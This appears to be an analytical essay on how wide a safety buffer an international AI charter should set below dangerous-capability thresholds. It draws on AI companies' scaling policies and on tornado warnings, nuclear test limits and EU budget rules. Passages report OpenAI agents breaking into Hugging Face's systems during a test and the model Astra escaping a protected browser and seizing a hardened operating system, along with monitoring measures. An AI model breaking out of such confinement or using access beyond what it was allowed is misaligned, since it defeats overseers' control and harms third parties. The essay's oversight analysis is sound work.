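A minimum test budget is easier to check than the quality of a test, since inspectors can count tokens and hours. The right minimum is hard to choose, though. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. On AISI's cyber tasks, newer models' scores were still rising at 50 million. A fixed figure would soon be out of date, so the charter could instead require testers to keep doubling the budget until the score stops rising, up to a stated limit. The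 minimum would be useful but a bad measure of test quality, because a laboratory could still waste the required tokens on a poor scaffold.

Later retests can reveal weak testing. METR's template calls for repeating the full evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every six months to allow for better methods. If a retest finds a larger gap than the laboratory claimed, the charter could widen the laboratory's next buffer. To deter a laboratory that could gain one doubling from weak testing, the expected penalty must exceed one doubling. If retests expose only half of such shortfalls, the penalty must exceed two doublings. This works only if the project will have a next model, so retests can supplement outside testing but can't replace it.

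### Who may move the buffer

Any number the drafters choose will need correcting. Scher and colleagues say that many of the thresholds in their draft agreement are guesses that need further study, and suggest that such details might stay out of the main text. They cite as precedent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settles the details of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency. That precedent supports the earlier suggestion to put the miss rate in the charter and leave the buffer to a technical body that updates its estimates.

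A rule that is easy to revise can also lose its force. In the discussion under Karnofsky's *responsible scaling policy v3*, one critic wrote that a company has not committed to pausing if it can "simply change the commitment any time". Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of framework to change dramatically. A charter's estimates should change with the evidence, but the party that wants to keep training should not be able to change them alone. Schuett and colleagues' respondents rejected thresholds set only by companies (−1.43) and, more mildly, those set only by governments (−0.42). They preferred panels that include researchers, civil society and affected people (1.08). Under the charter, the laboratory could submit evidence to the technical body but not vote.

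Widening the buffer should be easier than narrowing it, partly because it takes fewer retests to show that a buffer is too narrow than to show that it can safely be narrowed. Suppose the charter tolerates a 5% miss rate, and inspectors count a miss whenever a retest of an old model reveals a gap larger than the buffer. If the true rate is 5%, three or more misses in ten retests would happen only about 1% of the time, so ten retests can be enough to show that a buffer is too narrow. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, inspectors would need 59 retests in a row without a miss, which would take decades at a laboratory that trains a few models a year. In practice, inspectors would have to justify narrowing by the measured spread of the gaps, which takes fewer retests but assumes that the gaps follow a bell curve.

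These rules would put the difference into effect:

| Question | Widening | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A simple majority of the technical body | The technical body, then a large majority of the member states |
| On what evidence | One verified retest with a large unexplained gap | Several retests by at least two independent teams |
| When it takes effect | At once | After a waiting period, and never for a model that has already set off the trigger |
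| How long it lasts | One year, unless a second team confirms it | Until the next review |

METR's template has a simpler process for a single company. A committee approves any change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the company publishes the change with a log and links to earlier versions. A public log would be even more useful under a charter between states, because each state could see whether the buffer tended to narrow just before an important training run.

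The one-year limit on widening exists because a buffer that is easier to widen than to narrow tends to keep widening. If every surprising retest widened it permanently, nearly every model would eventually set off an alarm, and a state could obstruct the project just by continuing to find surprising results.

The technical body would also have to avoid counting the same discovery twice. If a new scaffold adds one doubling to old models' scores and inspectors use it in all later tests, measured scores already rise by about one doubling. Widening the buffer by another doubling would bring the trigger forward a second time. The buffer should grow only if the discovery gives reason to expect that undiscovered methods will add more than the drafters had assumed.

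## Do buffers strengthen or weaken a charter's credibility?

A charter is credible if its members, and governments outside it, expect training to stop when a model next sets off the trigger. Critics of wide buffers argue that needless halts weaken this expectation. Members lose money and ground with each halt, and after a few they learn to dispute the score, find an exception or rewrite the rule, so that nobody obeys a true alarm. Defenders of wide buffers reply that one missed crossing does more damage. If a model passes the danger line without triggering a halt, members learn, possibly from an attack, that the rule doesn't do what they wrote it to do.

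As evidence about the tests alone, a missed crossing does count for more. Suppose the members don't know whether the average elicitation gap is one doubling, as the drafters assumed, or two, and think both equally likely. A buffer of 2.645 doublings misses 5% of models at the danger line in the first case and 26% in the second. One missed crossing therefore raises the probability that the drafters were wrong from 50% to

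26 / (26 + 5) = 84%

A needless halt of a 40-hour model has the opposite effect. It happens 36% of the time if the gap is one doubling and only 9% of the time if it is two, so it raises to 80% the probability that the drafters were right. Members who follow the arithmetic should find a false halt slightly reassuring. They should also expect false halts, since 63% of the halts at the 40-hour trigger in the earlier example were false. At that rate, three in a row would all be false about a quarter of the time, even if the rule worked as intended.

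The arithmetic leaves out the cost of needless halts. A government that has paid for three may refuse a fourth, even if it accepts that the tests are sound. No joint project has yet had to obey a capability threshold, so the evidence on this comes from companies' thresholds and rules in other fields.

### Anthropic's ambiguous thresholds

An early dispute over an AI company's threshold was about whether it was binding. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a 50% score on the company's self-replication tasks was enough for level 3. In its test reports the next year, the company called the same score a "yellow line". A critic on an online forum accused it of turning a binding threshold into a mere warning without amending the policy. No model had reached the score, so Anthropic had not broken the rule, but the critic objected that it seemed prepared to do so if one did.

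An Anthropic employee replied that the difference was only in terminology. Staff used "yellow line" for the score past which they could no longer rule out the dangerous capability, and they thought this was the right point to bring in stronger safeguards. The yellow line had to be lower than the "red line", where the capability would definitely be present. Another reader pointed out that an appendix to the policy described the listed tasks as examples and placeholders. The critic then withdrew the accusation and accepted that the policy had been ambiguous. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had replaced the placeholder tasks with a different test, and that one could read the old policy as requiring a formal amendment first. It thought the new test gave stronger evidence.

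This dispute ended amicably because no decision depended on it. If a model had already reached the score and the rule had required a halt, each side could have defended a reasonable reading of the same ambiguous rule. Charter drafters can avoid at least this problem by stating whether the number is the threshold itself or only a sign that a threshold may be near.

In the same review, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer it had promised, and had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal, and an employee later said its models were far enough below the thresholds for the weak elicitation not to matter. If so, the distance made up for the weak testing, as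 a buffer should. But outsiders had only the company's word for that and for the original promise, and member states that distrust each other would want to see the tests.

The policy's next test came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* lists more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the model's weights. It also describes filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Activating these protections early gave Anthropic time to refine them, and the company said it might remove them if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. One reader of a critical forum post, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, was puzzled about the difference between a model that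 has reached level 3 and one that the company treats as if it had.

Anthropic's uncertainty about whether its models had passed a capability threshold didn't change its safeguards, but it mattered a great deal outside the company. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the rewritten policy, explains that the company had hoped to use evidence from an important threshold to persuade other developers and governments to act with it. But its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where they had clearly approached a threshold but might not have passed it. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't strong enough evidence that it was high. An extensive laboratory trial didn't settle the matter. The company kept its safeguards in place and concluded that its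 uncertainty made a weak case for joint action.

A similar problem will arise with any trigger set below the danger threshold. If the buffer works, the trigger is reached while the danger is still unproven, so reaching it can't serve as proof. A charter solves part of the problem because its members agree beforehand to act without proof, whereas Anthropic was trying to persuade companies and governments that had agreed to nothing. States outside the charter would still need persuading, as would members whose parliaments must approve the funding again each year.

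Nine months after activating the safeguards, Anthropic rewrote the policy and still could not establish whether the risk behind the alarm was high or low. The company could tolerate that uncertainty because the safeguards were not too burdensome. If the charter's members halted for nine months while testers looked for proof, they would lose more than two doublings of progress at the assumed rate. So the charter needs a rule for inconclusive results as well as a deadline for the deeper tests.

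Ambiguity also affected Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Once a model could fully do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company's policy required a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but added that ruling it out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Two weeks later the rewritten policy dropped this threshold and kept only a higher one, as Williams and Freund describe.

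The sequence closely fits the expectation that members will rewrite inconvenient rules, but the timing is weaker evidence than it looks because staff had been working on the rewrite for about a year. Anthropic also attributes the rewrite to a political climate hostile to regulation and to higher-level safeguards that no company could achieve alone. The sequence does show that a rule's author is badly placed to revise it just as it is about to become burdensome, because outsiders cannot tell a good reason from a convenient one.

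Williams and Freund think Anthropic lost some trust by rewriting its policy, because many people had taken its earlier commitment to pause as binding. The policy had always contained an escape clause, which in the first version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund still think an honest revision was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not have kept, or using the escape clause, which would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk it was adding.

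A charter's members would face the same temptation if a rival outside the charter kept training. Drafters could write a narrow exception in advance, or omit it and rely on the members to keep to the charter. Anthropic's experience suggests that hiding an exception in a footnote is the worst choice, because the people who rely on the rule learn of the exception only when it works against them.

### A true alarm at OpenAI

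OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also isolated the test environments and added monitors to read the model's written reasoning and interrupt risky actions.

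Twenty-five days later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the level. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a protected browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

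This is the one public case so far in which an AI company acted on "cannot rule out" and then confirmed the danger. It is encouraging for a warning design because the deeper tests took less than four weeks, the company accepted some delay, and the next warning from the same source should carry more weight. But the burden on OpenAI was fairly small, and the company was judging its own model. A member state that had to stop a national priority for six months would be in a different position.

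The Astra case is less encouraging as an example of a buffer. OpenAI had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level below Critical, and the first public warning about Astra came only 25 days before the confirmation that it met the definition of Critical. Astra had probably already reached that level when the warning came, in which case the 25 days were spent confirming this and provided no margin below the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September, two days after the confirmation. OpenAI argues that the delay had given it time to strengthen the safeguards, and cites a test in which Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. It also limited access to the most advanced cyber functions.

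The most severe stop of that summer followed a real incident. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra played no part in the break-in. It held back a larger run until 28 August. The incident led OpenAI to stop training, while a score led it to restrict work on one model. This is a single comparison between events that overlapped, but it fits the defenders' view that harm changes behaviour more than a test score does. It also suggests that a company might enforce its charter most strictly only after something has gone wrong.

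### Tornado warnings and the "cry wolf" effect

Weather forecasters issue enough alarms for researchers to study the effects of false ones. About three in four tornado warnings from the US National Weather Service are not followed by a tornado. This share, which forecasters call the false-alarm ratio, is about the same as the imagined charter's at the 26-hour trigger.

The main evidence that false alarms lead to deaths comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which compared tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 onwards across areas of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. Tornadoes harmed more people where the ratio was higher, even after the analysis accounted for tornado frequency, strength and warning time. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) cites an increase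 of 29% to 40% from Simmons and Sutter's work. However, casualty records don't show whether anyone ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that matter, such as housing.

Trainor and colleagues therefore asked people, within a month of each event, what they had done. The county's false-alarm ratio predicted how residents responded to a warning, but not how common they thought false alarms were. This is odd if false alarms affect responses by lowering trust. In *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Ripberger, Silva and colleagues found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both lowered trust in the Weather Service, and that people with less trust had weaker intentions to respond next time. These findings bear on both sides of the argument about charters, though the study measured intentions rather than actions.

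Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, dispute the worry that false alarms make people ignore warnings. They surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and compared the answers with five years of county records. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter or other precautions. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who perceived more false alarms were more likely to act, perhaps because people who pay attention to warnings also notice the wrong ones. Earlier studies of hurricanes and floods had also mostly found no cry-wolf effect.

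The survey's null result is less firm than its large sample suggests, because nearly all respondents lived with frequent false alarms, which makes it hard to tell how people would respond if false alarms were rare. On average, about 87% of warnings in respondents' counties had been false, and roughly 30% of respondents lived in counties where no recorded warning had been followed by a tornado. Across the literature as a whole, false alarms appear to have a modest effect on the public or none, and the evidence is not good enough to tell which.

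The effect on the people who issue the warnings is easier to see. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters have raised their threshold for warning. Their skill has not changed, so they now raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give less notice of the ones they catch. Simmons sees merit in the change. In the charter's terms, the forecasters narrowed the buffer without improving the test, while researchers were still arguing about whether the public had stopped listening. A charter's technical body could face the same pressure to narrow its buffer long before any member openly disobeyed.

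Tornado warnings and AI halts differ in who bears the cost. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. That is less than one hour per person each year, in return for a better chance of survival. Each household can ignore a warning but can't repeal the system. The whole cost of a halt falls on a few governments, which wrote the rule and can rewrite it. Even if the public had a limitless tolerance for false tornado warnings, drafters could infer little from it about a finance ministry's tolerance for halts.

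Findings about how to word warnings seem to transfer better. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports experiments by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn in which people trusted and followed winter weather warnings more when the warnings included a probability. Lim and colleagues note that reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference in those experiments. UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) treats frequent false alarms as a more serious problem, but also recommends openness to limit scepticism. An inspector could follow this advice, and avoid being wrong if a model proves harmless, by reporting that the model has set off the 40-hour trigger and that its chance of being at the danger line is currently estimated at 37%.

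### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union had to live with an uncertain measurement and no buffer. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons from 1976. Neither could measure the other's explosions directly. Each estimated the yield from seismic waves, using a relation of roughly this form:

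magnitude = a + 0.75 × log10(yield)

The constant a depends on the rock. The ground at the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, carried seismic waves more efficiently than the ground in Nevada, so a formula fitted to American tests overstated Soviet yields unless analysts corrected it. An error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about 36%. An error of 0.35, which is within the range seismologists came to accept for the difference between the sites, would make a 150-kiloton test look like one of about 440 kilotons.

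Even after a correction, American estimates were commonly uncertain by a factor of two. If that means 95% of estimates fell within a factor of two, the standard deviation was about half a doubling. Half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would then have looked like violations. A state would have had to stay below about 84 kilotons to keep the chance of an apparent violation on any one test to 5%. Over twenty tests at that size, it would still have had a 64% chance of at least one apparent violation. The two governments foresaw part of the problem and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

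From 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Moscow denied it and accused the United States of exceeding the limit. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. Data on calibration explosions would have helped to settle the argument, but the treaty provided for the two sides to exchange it only after they had ratified the treaty. Doubts about compliance were one reason the US Senate had not done so. That year each side measured an explosion at the other's site. A new protocol on verification followed, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990.

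So a limit with no buffer and a noisy measurement led to years of accusations, apparently without much cheating, until better measurement ended them. The limit itself survived, and both governments said throughout that they were keeping to it, although it wasn't yet legally in force. We can't tell from this case whether a buffer would have calmed the dispute, because nobody tried one, and some of the officials who doubted Soviet compliance opposed further limits on testing for other reasons. The limit also restricted neither side very much, since they could test most of the weapons they wanted to develop below it. Unlike those measurements, AI tests tend to read too low.

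A buffer would probably change what such a dispute is about. If the only threshold is 160 hours, a disputed score amounts to an accusation that the laboratory has already built something dangerous. A dispute over a 40-hour warning is a disagreement about whether to run more tests, which a government can lose without admitting to anything. The treaty's history also supports giving inspectors calibration data, such as old model weights for retesting, from the first day rather than as a reward for ratification.

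### The European Union's budget rules

The EU's Stability and Growth Pact did have a buffer, and its members bore the cost of obeying it. EU governments are supposed to keep their budget deficits within 3% of GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year. The 1997 pact asked them to aim for budgets close to balance or in surplus in normal times, so that a recession would not carry them over the limit. After 2005 each country had its own medium-term target. The European Commission calculated a minimum margin like this:

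minimum budget balance = −3 − (ε × output gap)

Here ε is how much the budget worsens, in points of GDP, when output falls 1% below normal, and the output gap is how far output falls in a bad slump, written as a negative number. If ε is 0.5 and the gap is −3%, the minimum is −1.5, a deficit of 1.5% of GDP in normal times, which leaves a guard band for recessions. As with the elicitation gap, nobody can observe the output gap directly, and economists often revise their estimates years later.

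Governments ignored the buffer before they broke the limit. In early 2002 the European Commission recommended formal early warnings to Germany and Portugal, but EU finance ministers declined to issue them. Germany's deficit passed 3% that year, and Portugal's was later found to have passed it in 2001. In November 2003, with Germany and France both over the limit, the ministers suspended the procedure that could have led to fines. The EU's Court of Justice annulled that decision in 2004, and in 2005 the governments amended the pact to allow more exceptions and longer deadlines.

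Critics of wide buffers predict that members will rewrite a rule after too many false alarms, but in this case the alarms were correct. The ministers set them aside because obeying would have meant cutting budgets during a downturn, and the members in trouble included the two largest economies in the euro area. Many economists did think the rule was badly designed, and the Commission's president, Romano Prodi, called it stupid because it was so rigid. But a wider or narrower buffer would hardly have changed the outcome.

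The pact also failed to catch a breach of its limit. In spring 2009 Greece reported a planned deficit of 3.7% of GDP for the year, and in October a new government put it at 12.5%. The debt crisis that followed discredited the rules far more than any early warning had, and it led governments to tighten them. Under rules adopted in 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends takes effect unless a large majority of governments votes against it. This was an improvement on paper, but in 2016 ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits and then cancelled the fines. When the EU rewrote the pact again in 2024, no government had paid a fine for an excessive deficit. The new rules still include a margin of 1.5% of GDP below the limit.

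The EU loosened its rules after alarms that were correct but expensive, and tightened them after a missed crossing. The tightening should reassure drafters of an AI charter somewhat, but only if they could still learn from a missed crossing. The EU had decades, a measurable quantity and a harm that built up slowly, whereas a model past the danger threshold might do most of its damage in a single event.

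When one EU country overspends, the others have a reason to discipline it, because they may have to pay for a rescue. In a joint laboratory, a halt sets back every member at once, so no group of members has a similar reason to enforce the rule against the others. Governments outside the project would be the most likely to insist on a halt, because they share the danger but lose nothing by it. The drafters could give them seats on the technical body that sets the buffer.
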